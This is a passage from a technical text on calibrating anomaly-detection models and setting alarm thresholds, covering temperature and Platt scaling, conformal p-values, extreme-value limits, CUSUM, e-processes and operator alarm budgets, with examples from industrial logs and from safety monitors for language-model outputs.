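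For a likelihood detector, scaling preserves the order of tokens only within each prediction, so it doesn't affect a top-k rule. But a surprisal alarm compares tokens from different predictions, and scaling can change their order. In situation A from the second section, the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.995 and 0.005, and in situation B it gives a hundred tokens 0.01 each.

| Temperature | Rare token in A | Any token in B | More surprising |
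|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | Rare token in A |
| 1.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | About equal |
| 2 | 0.066 | 0.01 | Any token in B |

The hundred tokens in B are equally likely, so changing the temperature doesn't change their probabilities. The rare token in A becomes more likely as the temperature rises, and above a temperature of only about 1.15 it is more likely than each token in B. With an alarm limit of 0.01, the monitor flags both at $T = 1$. At $T = 2$ it no longer flags the rare token in A but still flags every event in B.

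Temperature scaling can still reverse a ranking when tail mass replaces surprisal. In situation C, where one token has a probability of 0.9 and a hundred others have 0.001 each, the rare tokens have a tail mass of 0.1. If another distribution has two tokens with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, the less likely one has a tail mass of 0.12. The rare tokens in C are therefore more suspicious before scaling, but less suspicious at $T = 2$, where the tail masses become 0.77 and 0.27. Temperature scaling can also reorder the records of a supervised detector that distinguishes three or more conditions, because the detector also compares probabilities from distributions with different shapes.

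A temperature that improves calibration can make a likelihood detector better or worse at finding faults, depending on which events move up the anomaly ranking. The only way to know is to repeat the detection test after scaling.

### Corrections for two verdicts

Platt scaling, the older method from which Guo and colleagues derived temperature scaling, adds an offset:

$$p = \sigma(az + b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

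Here $z$ is the fault logit minus the normal logit. Temperature scaling is the special case with $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$. Because it has no offset, it cannot move a probability across 50%, which is a serious restriction after training on a rebalanced set. In the second section, a detector trained on equal numbers of faults and normal events scored an event at 91% when its true fault probability was 1%. No temperature can lower that score below 50%, but Platt scaling corrects it exactly by subtracting 6.9 from every $z$.

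The two-level detector from the same section shows how temperature scaling and Platt scaling differ when both use labelled data. It gave each of 99,900 normal events a fault probability of 0.0001 and each of 100 faults a probability of 0.01. The best temperature is 1.21, which raises the probability for each fault only to 0.022. Platt scaling with softened labels raises it to 0.99.

Beta calibration has three parameters:

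$$\hat p = \sigma\bigl(a\log p - b\log(1-p) + c\bigr)$$

*Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) points out that setting $a = b$ gives Platt scaling, and setting $c = 0$ as well gives temperature scaling. Letting $a$ and $b$ differ allows small and large probabilities to change by different amounts, since $a$ mainly affects those near 0 and $b$ those near 1. With $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and $c = 0$, a fault probability of 0.0001 barely changes, while a probability of 0.9999 falls to 0.99. This suits a detector that is overconfident only when it reports a fault.

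The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) lists another advantage of beta calibration: it can leave probabilities unchanged if they are already right. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) notes that Platt scaling cannot do this, which is true when its input is a probability. When the input is a logit, setting $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ leaves the probabilities unchanged.

All these corrections preserve the order of the scores as long as $a$ and $b$ are positive, but sometimes that order is wrong. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, analyse two classes whose measurements follow normal distributions with different variances. If a logistic regression classifier is used on such data, the right correction includes the square of the logit. Suppose the logits of normal records have a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of faults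 have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The odds of a fault are then about 80 times as high at a logit of −9 as at −4, because normal records almost never score so low. Temperature scaling cannot reproduce this, since it always assigns a lower fault probability to a lower logit.

Histogram binning sorts predictions into bins and replaces every probability in a bin with the frequency observed there, so it doesn't require choosing a formula. In the example with ten verdicts, it would replace the confidences with 0.83 and 0.75, which match the data perfectly but are based on only six and four records. Isotonic regression also fits a step function, but it sets the boundaries from the data and never lets the corrected probability fall as the score rises. Both methods give many records the same probability. If the top bin contains 1,000 records, 10 of them faults, every record in it gets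 1%, and an analyst can no longer use the probabilities to decide which to inspect first. A bin without faults gets a fault probability of exactly zero.

### Corrections for many tokens

Vector scaling gives each class or token its own multiplier and offset. Matrix scaling also lets every logit affect every other one:

$$q = \operatorname{softmax}(Wz + b)$$

where $W$ is a square matrix and $b$ a list of offsets. The number of parameters grows quickly with the vocabulary:

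| Vocabulary | Temperature | Vector | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 templates (HDFS log) | 1 | 58 | 870 |
| 408 tokens (vehicle messages) | 1 | 816 | 166,872 |
| 16,000 tokens (car Ethernet) | 1 | 32,000 | 256 million |

In principle, vector scaling could correct a rare token that occurs ten times as often as the model predicts, because it can raise that token's offset alone. But if a token never appears in the calibration set, lowering its offset always reduces the log loss, so an unrestricted fit pushes its probability towards zero. The method therefore needs a penalty on large changes, and this penalty largely determines the result for the rarest tokens.

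Guo and colleagues compared the methods on image and text classifiers. The table gives ECE in percent for some of their datasets:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Isotonic | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (110-layer ResNet) | 16.53 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 25.49 | 4.99 | 2.66 |
| Bird species | 9.19 | 1.85 | 3.00 | 21.13 | 5.22 | 4.34 |
| Car models | 4.30 | 2.35 | 2.37 | 10.50 | 4.29 | 1.74 |
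| Film reviews, two classes | 6.63 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.65 | 1.93 |
| Reuters news | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 1.58 | 1.15 | 1.75 |

Temperature scaling reduced ECE by more than 90% on CIFAR-100. Matrix scaling increased it there, because it fitted 10,100 parameters to 5,000 images. The classifier for Reuters news was already well calibrated, and most corrections made its calibration slightly worse. Vector scaling learned nearly the same multiplier for every class, which suggests that these networks were about equally overconfident across classes. These are all classifiers for ordinary categories, and ECE here covers only the top choice, so the gains provide little evidence about rare tokens or faults.

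Berta and colleagues argue that matrix scaling failed because it was not regularized. Their version first fits a temperature and then adds the other parameters, with penalties that weaken as the calibration set grows. They report clear improvements over standard temperature, vector and matrix scaling. However, Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only one of these linear corrections that never changes the model's top choice. Any richer linear correction could therefore change a verdict from "anomalous" to "normal". Such a change may be an improvement, but the designer has to test the corrected system as a new detector.

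### Temperatures that depend on the input

A single temperature mostly reflects the most common kind of token in the calibration set. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that a single temperature therefore suits language poorly, because the few words that contain the answer matter most. Their method, adaptive temperature scaling, adds a small network that uses the model's internal state to compute a separate temperature for each token prediction. A single temperature may suit a car's messages poorly for a similar reason, since they contain a few informative digits among many predictable ones.

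They trained it on general instructions and tested chat models on three sets of questions. The table gives ECE for Llama-2-Chat, a chat model from Meta, in the version with 7 billion parameters:

| Questions | Uncorrected | One temperature | Vector scaling | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.324 | 0.125 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.211 | 0.069 |
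| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.499 | 0.197 |

For the 13-billion-parameter version, however, a single temperature did almost as well on TriviaQA, with an ECE of 0.065 against 0.061, and had a better Brier score.

Much of the gain comes from a changed loss function, which makes the method less suitable for likelihood detectors. When the model's top token is right, the loss falls as the model's confidence in it rises. When the top token is wrong, the loss is lowest if the model gives all tokens equal probability, whichever token occurred. If the vocabulary contains only the two tokens in situation A and both parts of the loss have equal weight, the loss is minimized by giving the rare token a probability of 0.0025, half its true frequency. The method can therefore improve confidence in answers while making the probabilities of rare tokens less accurate.

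*Thermometer* takes a different approach, for tasks that have no labelled data. Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, trained a small network on many labelled tasks to predict a temperature from the model's internal representation of a question. For a new task, they average its predictions over the unlabelled questions and use that one temperature throughout. They tested this on 57 exam subjects with Llama-2-Chat 7B, leaving out each subject in turn:

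| Method | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.260 |
| One temperature fitted on the other subjects | 0.119 |
| Thermometer | 0.078 |
| Temperature fitted on the subject's own labels | 0.062 |

Thermometer beat ordinary temperature scaling when the new subject had fewer than about 30 labelled questions. It did no better, within the margin of error, than a temperature fitted on other tasks when the tasks were more varied. It might help an operator who has labelled faults from several plants and is opening another, although it worked much better with ten training tasks than with five. It is less useful for a likelihood detector, which can be calibrated without labels.

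Shen and colleagues also found that one temperature per task worked slightly better than a separate one for each question, which seems to contradict the case for adaptive scaling. The two experiments used different training data and different losses, so they do not show how finely a temperature should vary. Finer variation has another drawback for alarms, because giving every prediction its own temperature can change how even a two-class detector ranks its records.

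### Ambiguous records and whole sequences

Suppose half of a detector's records are clear cases and the other half are indistinguishable from records of the opposite class. A network that has memorised its training set may have the same high confidence on both. It is right on all the clear cases and half of the ambiguous ones, or 75% overall, so the best temperature sets every confidence to 0.75. The average confidence then matches the accuracy, but 0.75 is too low for the clear records and too high for the ambiguous ones.

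Chidambaram and Ge (2023) prove a stronger result in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*. When there are many classes, even a temperature chosen with full knowledge of the true probabilities can leave such a network little better than random guessing. If two of a thousand classes overlap, each of those two should have a probability of 0.5, but raising the temperature moves all thousand probabilities towards 0.001. The proof assumes that the network fits its training data perfectly and that its outputs change little between nearby inputs. A likelihood detector trained on each log entry only once or twice is less likely to fit its training data perfectly. Chidambaram and Ge recommend changing the training instead, using Mixup, which blends pairs of training examples and their labels.

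The probabilities of whole sequences may also still be inaccurate after a temperature is fitted token by token. Suppose "retry" makes up 1% of the events in a log and always comes in bursts of ten. A model that ignores context and gives "retry" a probability of 0.01 every time is right on average, so its best temperature is 1. It gives a burst a probability of $10^{-20}$, or a surprisal of 46 nats. But a burst begins about once in 1,000 events, which is a surprisal of only 6.9 nats. An alarm based on total surprisal would therefore treat a routine burst as practically impossible.

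Raising the temperature of each token can make sequences less varied. Mattei and Loureiro give an example with two tokens, each either 0 or 1. The first is slightly more likely to be 1. The second is nearly random after a 1 and almost certain after a 0. Raising a very low temperature makes the first token less certain, but it also makes 0 more common as the first token, and the second token is then easy to predict. With their probabilities, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the entropy of the pair from 1.077 to 1.053 nats. Scaling the probability of the whole sequence at once would avoid this, but it requires a sum over every possible sequence.

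### When the data change after fitting

Guo and colleagues assume that the calibration set and the later data come from the same distribution. A single temperature can sometimes work beyond that distribution. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of a chat model on several tasks. Reinforcement learning had made the model overconfident, apparently in a similar way across those tasks.

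Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, found less consistent results with four open language models. They fitted temperatures either on general instructions or on the same kind of exam questions as in the test. They compared these with their own method, which they call CALM. The table gives ECE:

| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature from general instructions | Temperature from exam questions | CALM from general instructions |
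|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.088 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 | 0.082 |

A temperature fitted to matching data gave the lowest error for all four models in the table. For two of them, a temperature fitted to the wrong kind of data was worse than no correction.

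CALM is a bilevel method: it solves one fitting problem inside another. The inner problem trains the model's weights to minimise log loss. The outer problem adjusts a multiplier and an offset for each token to make the model's predictions on held-out inputs as uncertain as possible. CALM changes the weights, so it is further training rather than post-hoc calibration. It can also reduce accuracy, which fell from 59.8% to 51.6% for Mistral. Jin and colleagues advise caution about the exact margins for Llama and Mistral because the results varied between runs.

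The outer problem favours uncertainty because chat models are usually overconfident. A likelihood detector trained only to predict the next token may not have this bias. If its probabilities are already about right, increasing their uncertainty raises the probabilities of rare tokens and can suppress alarms.

After a software update, an operator can refit a likelihood detector's temperature within minutes from new records, but those records may already contain a fault. If the update has left a sensor sending erratic values, the model will often predict them wrongly, and refitting will raise the temperature. The higher temperature lowers the surprisal of the erratic values, so they are less likely to trigger an alarm.

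## Setting alarm thresholds from held-out normal data

An engineer can set an alarm threshold without correcting the model's probabilities. She runs the monitor on normal records that the model did not train on and sets the threshold so that an acceptably small fraction of the scores exceeds it. She only compares scores with the threshold, so a surprisal of 9.2 nats need not correspond to a true probability of one in 10,000.

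### The empirical quantile

To allow false alarms on 1% of normal events, the engineer sorts 10,000 held-out scores and sets the alarm threshold at the empirical 99% quantile, just below the hundredth highest score. The order of the scores alone determines which events raise an alarm, so a correction such as temperature scaling matters only if it reorders events.

Luo (2026), in *Whetstones*, set limits in this way for a small sequence model that scores operating-system events. The model represents each event as eight tokens, one per field, such as the process name, the parent process and the time since the last event. Luo first scored each event by the highest surprisal among its tokens, but a single rare token could then mask anomalies in the other fields. Luo therefore gave each field its own limit, at the 99.5th percentile of its surprisal on normal records and never below 1. If each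 of the eight fields raises a false alarm on 0.5% of normal events, between 0.5% and 4% of normal events raise at least one, depending on how often the fields coincide. After fitting limits on new machines, Luo measured a false-alarm rate of 3.84% there.

More training data reduced false alarms considerably:

| Training events | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 87,000 | 3.75% |
| 268,000 | 1.75% |
| 436,000 | 1.00% |

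Luo kept the detection margin fixed in this comparison and claims to have proved that moving the threshold could not have achieved the same result. With the original model, a threshold of 2.435 gave the 3.75% in the first row and a margin of 3.2. Reaching 1% required a threshold of at least 8, where the margin was 0.98. If the margin is the attack's score divided by the threshold, both figures imply an attack score of about 7.8, so the higher threshold would have missed the attack. This is an observation about one detector, reported by its builder. No threshold worked for that model's scores, but a different score might have separated the attack from normal events without more data.

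### Conformal p-values

An empirical quantile is slightly too optimistic. If the limit is the highest of 99 calibration scores, none of those scores exceeds it, but a new normal event still has a 1 in 100 chance of doing so. The conformal p-value allows for this by counting the new event along with the others. For a new score $s$ and calibration scores $S_1, \dots, S_n$, it is

$$p(s) = \frac{1 + |\{i : S_i \ge s\}|}{n+1}$$

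If four of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the p-value is at most $\alpha$ has a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$.

The proof assumes only that a new normal event is exchangeable with the calibration events, so all orderings of the $n+1$ scores are equally likely. The new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from highest to lowest. If it is the $k$-th highest and there are no ties, its p-value is $k/(n+1)$. This is at most $\alpha$ for $\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$ of the $n+1$ ranks, so the probability that the p-value is at most $\alpha$ is itself at most $\alpha$. Ties can only raise the p-value and make alarms rarer.

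The proof holds however good or bad the model is. The scores can come from a badly calibrated network or even a random number generator. But the calibration records must not be ones the model trained on, since it would assign them higher probabilities than new records and the limit would be too low.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out that this may not satisfy someone who has only one. For a single calibration set, the true false-alarm rate follows a beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$, where $\ell = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$. Its relative spread is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$. With 1,600 scores and a target of 1%, the true rate has about a 3% chance of exceeding 1.5%.

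Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that, for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, keep the false-alarm rate at or below the alarm level for every level at once. With 1,000 scores and a share of 90%, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038. The smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to about 0.0046, so a monitor that uses these p-values with a limit of 0.001 would never raise an alarm.

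The false-alarm rate is also an average over operating modes. If maintenance makes up 1% of events and the overall rate is 0.1%, all the false alarms could occur during maintenance, where the rate would be 10%. A limit on tail mass controls the rate in every mode, but only if the model's probabilities are accurate. An engineer with enough records of each mode can instead set a separate conformal limit for each.

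### The alarm budget

A system that produces ten events a second produces 864,000 a day. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, which sounds strict, gives 86 false alarms a day. The smallest possible conformal p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a stricter rate needs more calibration scores:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Fewest calibration scores | Time to record them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 864 a day | 999 | 100 seconds |
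| 1 in 10,000 | 86 a day | 9,999 | 17 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8.6 a day | 99,999 | 2.8 hours |
| 1 in 864,000 | 1 a day | 863,999 | 1 day |
| 1 in 26 million | 1 a month | 26 million | 30 days |

The shortest usable recording lasts as long as the average interval the operator wants between false alarms. With a recording that short, the limit is the single highest score, so it depends heavily on chance. In the fourth row, there is a 37% chance that the true average exceeds one false alarm a day, and a 5% chance that it exceeds three. To be 90% sure that the true average is at most one a day, the engineer needs about 2 million scores, or 2.3 days of records. The stricter p-values of Bates and colleagues would require about 4 million, because their guarantee covers every alarm level, not just this one.

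Process industries have published limits on how many alarms an operator can handle. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (2001) gives average rates for steady operation, which convert as follows for a system with ten events a second:

| Alarm rate | The guideline's assessment | Alarms a day | Share of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than one per 10 minutes | Very likely to be acceptable | Under 144 | Under 1 in 6,000 |
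| One per 5 minutes | Manageable | 288 | 1 in 3,000 |
| One per 2 minutes | Likely to be over-demanding | 720 | 1 in 1,200 |
| More than one per minute | Very likely to be unacceptable | Over 1,440 | Over 1 in 600 |

The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), which draws on the international alarm standards, sets a similar target of about one alarm per ten minutes for each operator console and rates more than two in that time as poor. It bases this on an operator needing about ten minutes to assess a situation, act and see the process respond.

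A monitor with 86 false alarms a day stays within this limit, but it uses 60% of an allowance that also has to cover every real alarm and every other system on the console. With ten such monitors there would be a false alarm every 100 seconds. To stay under 144 a day between them, each would need a rate below 1 in 60,000. Luo's best rate of 1% would produce 8,640 false alarms a day at ten events a second, which is 60 times the limit. (Luo's full system combines these scores with other evidence, so this is not its final alarm rate.)

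Operators may ignore alarms even when the average rate is near the published limits. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing for the oil and gas industry, describes the 1998 explosions at an Australian gas plant that killed two people. Investigators found that operators routinely ignored alarms, which averaged 300 to 400 a day, a rate only slightly worse than "manageable" on the Norwegian scale.

An operator who reviews alarms in daily batches can limit the share of alarms that are false instead of the number of false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the day's $m$ p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the $k$ events with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that, with conformal p-values, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged events is at most $\alpha$, and the operator does not need to know the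 base rate. But to flag ten faults among 864,000 events with $\alpha$ at 10%, the procedure needs p-values of about 1 in 864,000, which again requires a full day of calibration scores.

### Limits beyond the highest observed score

Extreme value theory offers a way to set a limit that no calibration score has reached. Its central result here is the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, on which *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024) bases its alarm limits. For many distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high value $u$ approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

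$$P(S > u + y \mid S > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\gamma y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\gamma}$$

The scale $\sigma$ and shape $\gamma$ come from the scores above $u$. A positive shape gives a heavy tail, a shape of zero an exponential one, and a negative shape a tail that ends at a finite value. If $N_u$ of $n$ scores exceed $u$, the limit for a false-alarm rate $q$ is

$$z_q = u + \frac{\sigma}{\gamma}\left[\left(\frac{qn}{N_u}\right)^{-\gamma} - 1\right]$$

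Suppose an engineer has 10,000 normal scores, 17 minutes' worth, and 200 of them exceed 5 nats. With a scale of 1 nat, the limits for one false alarm a day are:

| Shape $\gamma$ | Alarm limit (nats) |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 11.2 |
| 0 | 14.8 |
| 0.1 | 21.5 |

With 200 scores above $u$, the standard error of the shape is about 0.07, so we can hardly tell these rows apart. If the engineer sets the alarm threshold to 14.8 and the true shape is 0.1, the monitor raises about 19 false alarms a day instead of one. A lower $u$ gives more scores to fit, but some of them are ordinary scores that do not follow the tail distribution, as *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021) explains.

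Siffer and colleagues (2017) adapted the method to continuous monitoring in an algorithm called SPOT. It fits the tail on an initial stretch of scores and then treats each new score in one of three ways, which *Online Electric Vehicle Charging Detection Based on Memory-based Transformer* (2024) sets out:

- A score below $u$ counts as normal and leaves the limit unchanged.
- A score between $u$ and the alarm limit raises no alarm but enters the tail fit, so the limit moves.
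- A score above the limit raises an alarm and does not enter the fit.

The last rule stops a sudden fault from raising its own alarm limit. A fault that grows slowly can still raise the limit, because its early scores fall in the middle range. SPOT also assumes the distribution of scores does not change. A variant, DSPOT, relaxes this assumption slightly by first subtracting a moving average of the normal scores.

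According to *A Framework for End-to-End Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Transportation Networks* (2019), Siffer and colleagues recommend setting $u$ at the 98% quantile and $q$ between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. At ten events a second, even the lowest recommended $q$ implies about nine false alarms a day. The detector in *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) multiplies SPOT's limit by another factor, so $q$ is no longer the rate at which normal scores are expected to exceed the limit unless that factor is 1.

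The theorem does not help with kinds of normal operation that the recording missed. If a backup runs once a month and the calibration data cover a week without one, the fitted tail contains no information about the backup's scores. An engineer also cannot confirm a rate of 1 in 864,000 without recording about as many events as the conformal method needs. She can, however, fit the tail on part of the data and check on the rest whether scores exceed its 1-in-10,000 threshold about that often.

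### Accumulating evidence

A faint fault may never produce a score above a limit strict enough for one false alarm a day. Sequential methods can detect it by adding up small departures from normal. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total:

$$C_t = \max(0,\ C_{t-1} + s_t - k)$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds a limit $b$. Suppose the mean surprisal is 0.3 nats in normal operation and 0.8 during a fault, and the engineer sets $k$ to 0.55. In normal operation, $C_t$ tends to fall and stays near zero. During the fault, it rises by 0.25 nats per event on average, so it passes a limit of 10 after about 40 events, or four seconds, even if no single event is surprising.

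CUSUM works best when the engineer knows roughly how large a change to expect, because $k$ has to lie between the mean score in normal operation and the mean score after the change. If she has accurate models of both normal operation, $p$, and the fault, $r$, she can replace $s_t - k$ with $\log(r/p)$. The average time between false alarms is then at least $e^b$ events, so a limit of $b = 13.7$ nats keeps false alarms to about one a day or fewer on average. This bound assumes that $p$ is right in every context, which next-token calibration does not guarantee. Without such accurate models, she has to run CUSUM on long recordings of normal operation and count the alarms.

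E-values give a different kind of guarantee. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value in normal operation is at most 1, whatever came before. The ratio $r/p$ qualifies when $p$ is exact, because its expected value is

$$\sum_v p_v \frac{r_v}{p_v} = \sum_v r_v = 1$$

Multiplying the e-values of successive events gives a running product $M_t$, an example of an e-process. Ville's inequality states that

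$$P(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any time}) \le \alpha$$

In betting terms, the product $M_t$ is the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays a game that is fair or unfavorable. The chance that this wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, and this bound holds even if the monitor checks $M_t$ after every event.

The valve sensor from the fourth section normally reads "open" 90% of the time. The model of a stuck sensor gives a repeat of the last reading a probability of 0.99, so each repeated "open" multiplies the product by 0.99/0.9, or 1.1, and the product passes 100 after 49 repeats. But if the sensor works normally for 100 readings first, the logarithm of the product typically falls by about 51 nats, and a sensor that then sticks needs about 540 repeated readings to bring the product back to 1. E-processes therefore suit records with a clear beginning, such as a login session. CUSUM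 avoids the delay by never letting its total drop below zero, but it limits how often false alarms occur rather than the chance of ever having one.

Combining conformal p-values over a window can produce too many false alarms, even if each p-value is valid. Fisher's method sums their logarithms and assumes they are independent, but p-values from the same calibration set are slightly correlated. Bates and colleagues show that this matters when the window is large compared with the calibration set. If the window contains three times as many events as the calibration set, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 20.5%. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is at least 71.7%.

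### A single threshold against sequential tests

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared a threshold with sequential tests as ways to stop a language model's unsafe or wrong outputs. In the main experiments, a separate model trained to judge the output, such as LLaMA Guard, produced the score, so the detectors were supervised. The threshold monitor raises an alarm at the first step $t$ where the judged probability of safety, $s_t$, falls below a limit $\lambda$.

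They chose the limit by risk control, which sets a parameter so that an expected loss stays below a tolerance $\epsilon$. The loss here is 1 if a safe output raises an alarm at any step and 0 otherwise. If $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the share of safe calibration outputs that raise an alarm, the chosen limit is the highest $\lambda$ that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \epsilon$$

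This applies the conformal p-value rule to the lowest safety score in each output. A second version uses an upper confidence bound on the risk, so the tolerance holds for most individual calibration sets, not only on average.

The sequential tests came from *E-valuator* (Sadhuka et al., 2025), which estimates how much more likely the scores so far are for a failing output than for a successful one and uses this ratio as an e-process. One version raises an alarm when the ratio reaches $1/\alpha$, a threshold based on Ville's inequality, and the other sets the threshold from held-out successful outputs.

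On mathematical problems, both threshold rules kept false alarms within the tolerance. The first version of E-valuator exceeded tolerances of 5% and 10% on outputs from Mistral-7B. This may be because Ville's inequality requires the true ratio, and the method has only an estimate. The second version of E-valuator stayed within the tolerance and detected about as many wrong solutions as the threshold with a confidence bound. On harmful conversations, the ranking of the methods depended on the dataset.

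The thresholds raised alarms earlier, about halfway through a wrong solution. Schirmer and colleagues measured the delay before an alarm only on the failures that each monitor caught, so some of the difference may come from hard cases that only the sequential tests detected. The tolerances are also far too loose for a control room, since at 5%, one safe output in twenty triggers an alarm.

### Dependent records and changed systems

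Machine events depend on one another, so 864,000 scores from a single day are still only one observation of how days vary. Suppose a tenth of a plant's days are busy, and on those days 1% of normal events score higher than anything on a quiet day. If an engineer calibrates on one quiet day's 864,000 scores and sets the threshold at the highest, each busy day will bring 8,640 false alarms. The average is then 864 a day, although the table in the budget section lists one a day.

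A safer method treats each day as a single unit and uses its highest score. If the threshold is the highest score in 30 days of records, the chance of a false alarm on a new day is at most 1 in 31. The proof now requires only that days be exchangeable, so events within a day may depend on one another in any way. Schirmer and colleagues' monitor handles dependence similarly, by treating a whole output as one unit. However, a rate of one false alarm a year requires about a year of records, and weekly patterns and slow drift can still make the days non-exchangeable.

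Dependence also makes false alarms cluster. A retry loop may produce 86 false alarms in a few minutes and none for the rest of the day. A daily average does not reveal this burst. The IChemE Safety Centre defines more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an alarm flood, which an operator cannot manage effectively.

Distribution shift breaks the guarantee more directly, because the new events are no longer exchangeable with the calibration events. Luo measured the effect of a large shift by applying limits fitted on a physical host to virtual machines. The 99.5th percentile for the time between events was 4.3 on the host and 10.5 on the virtual machines, so the host's limit flagged many normal intervals. The overall false-alarm rate was 92%. Fitting new limits on each machine reduced it to 12%, and training one model on data from several virtual machines reduced it to 9.5%. The rate of 3.84%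 on new machines came from such a joint model with limits fitted on 20 minutes of local records. At ten events a second, 20 minutes gives 12,000 scores, which is enough to estimate a rate of 0.5% but not one of 1 in 864,000.

Several recent methods are meant to detect when a guarantee has stopped holding. A conformal martingale turns each new p-value into an e-value, for example $1/(2\sqrt{p})$, and multiplies the results. The product grows if small p-values become more common than they should be. Schirmer and colleagues name two methods from 2025 that use e-processes to track evidence of excessive risk. WATCH, by Prinster and colleagues, uses weighted conformal martingales, and the other method, by Timans and colleagues, is for unknown shifts. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), on monitors for language-model agents, proposes a frozen audit of how well a fixed threshold transfers.

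An operator can use these checks to learn that the limit needs refitting, but not to choose the new limit. The checks also cannot show whether a software update or a fault changed the scores, so refitting the limit, like refitting a temperature, risks silencing the alarm for a fault.

### What a false-alarm rate says about missed faults

The conformal guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that a monitor detects faults. A monitor that ignores its input and gives each event a random score satisfies the guarantee exactly, but with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, it also flags only one fault in 10,000. A surprisal monitor does no better on the stuck valve sensor, because readings that never vary have lower total surprisal than normal ones. More calibration data would make the false-alarm rate more certain but would not help detect that fault.

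Two scores with the same false-alarm rate can differ greatly in how many faults they detect. Schirmer and colleagues replaced a trained judge of mathematical reasoning with the lowest log-probability that Mistral-7B assigned to any token in each step of its own solution. At a tolerance of about 30%, monitors using the trained judge detected over 90% of wrong solutions, while those using token probabilities detected around half.

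An engineer can limit missed faults in the same way as false alarms, by choosing $\lambda$ so that the monitor misses few enough known faults. Schirmer and colleagues kept misses within the tolerance this way, but a low miss rate came with a high false-alarm rate. A tolerance of 5% requires at least 19 labelled faults, even if the monitor catches them all. Future faults must also be exchangeable with the labelled ones, and an operator has little reason to assume this of a kind of fault that has never occurred before.

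## What confident errors do to automated decisions

A monitor that acts without a person has to weigh false alarms against missed faults. Let $C_F$ be the cost of a false alarm, $C_M$ the cost of a missed fault and $p$ the fault probability. If an alarm prevents all the damage, raising it costs $(1-p)\,C_F$ on average and staying silent costs $p\,C_M$. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

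If a missed fault is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the monitor should raise an alarm when the probability of a fault exceeds 1%. A detector that assigns a probability of 0.2% to a real fault falls below this threshold, so the monitor classifies the fault as normal with 99.8% confidence.

One such miss doesn't prove that the detector is miscalibrated, because one in 500 events with that score should be a fault. The damage depends on how many of them really are. Suppose 10,000 events have a score of 0.2%:

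| Faults among the 10,000 events | Cost of passing them all | Cost of an alarm for each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (0.2%, as the score implies) | 1,980 | 9,980 |
| 300 (3%) | 29,700 | 9,700 |

In the first row, passing the events is the right decision even though it lets 20 faults through. In the second, faults are fifteen times as common as the score implies, and trusting the score costs 20,000 more than sounding the alarm every time. A wrong probability changes the decision only when the cut lies between it and the true probability, so a fifteenfold error can also be harmless. If events with a score of 5% have a true fault probability of 75%, the alarm sounds either way.

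### Which cases reach a reviewer

Designers often add a review band, a range of scores for which a person makes the decision. Suppose a person checks every verdict with a confidence below 90%, which means every fault probability between 10% and 90%. A fault with a score of 0.2% falls outside this band, so nobody sees it. If the alarm threshold is 1%, every "normal" verdict has a confidence of at least 99%, so the reviewer sees only events that would have raised an alarm anyway.

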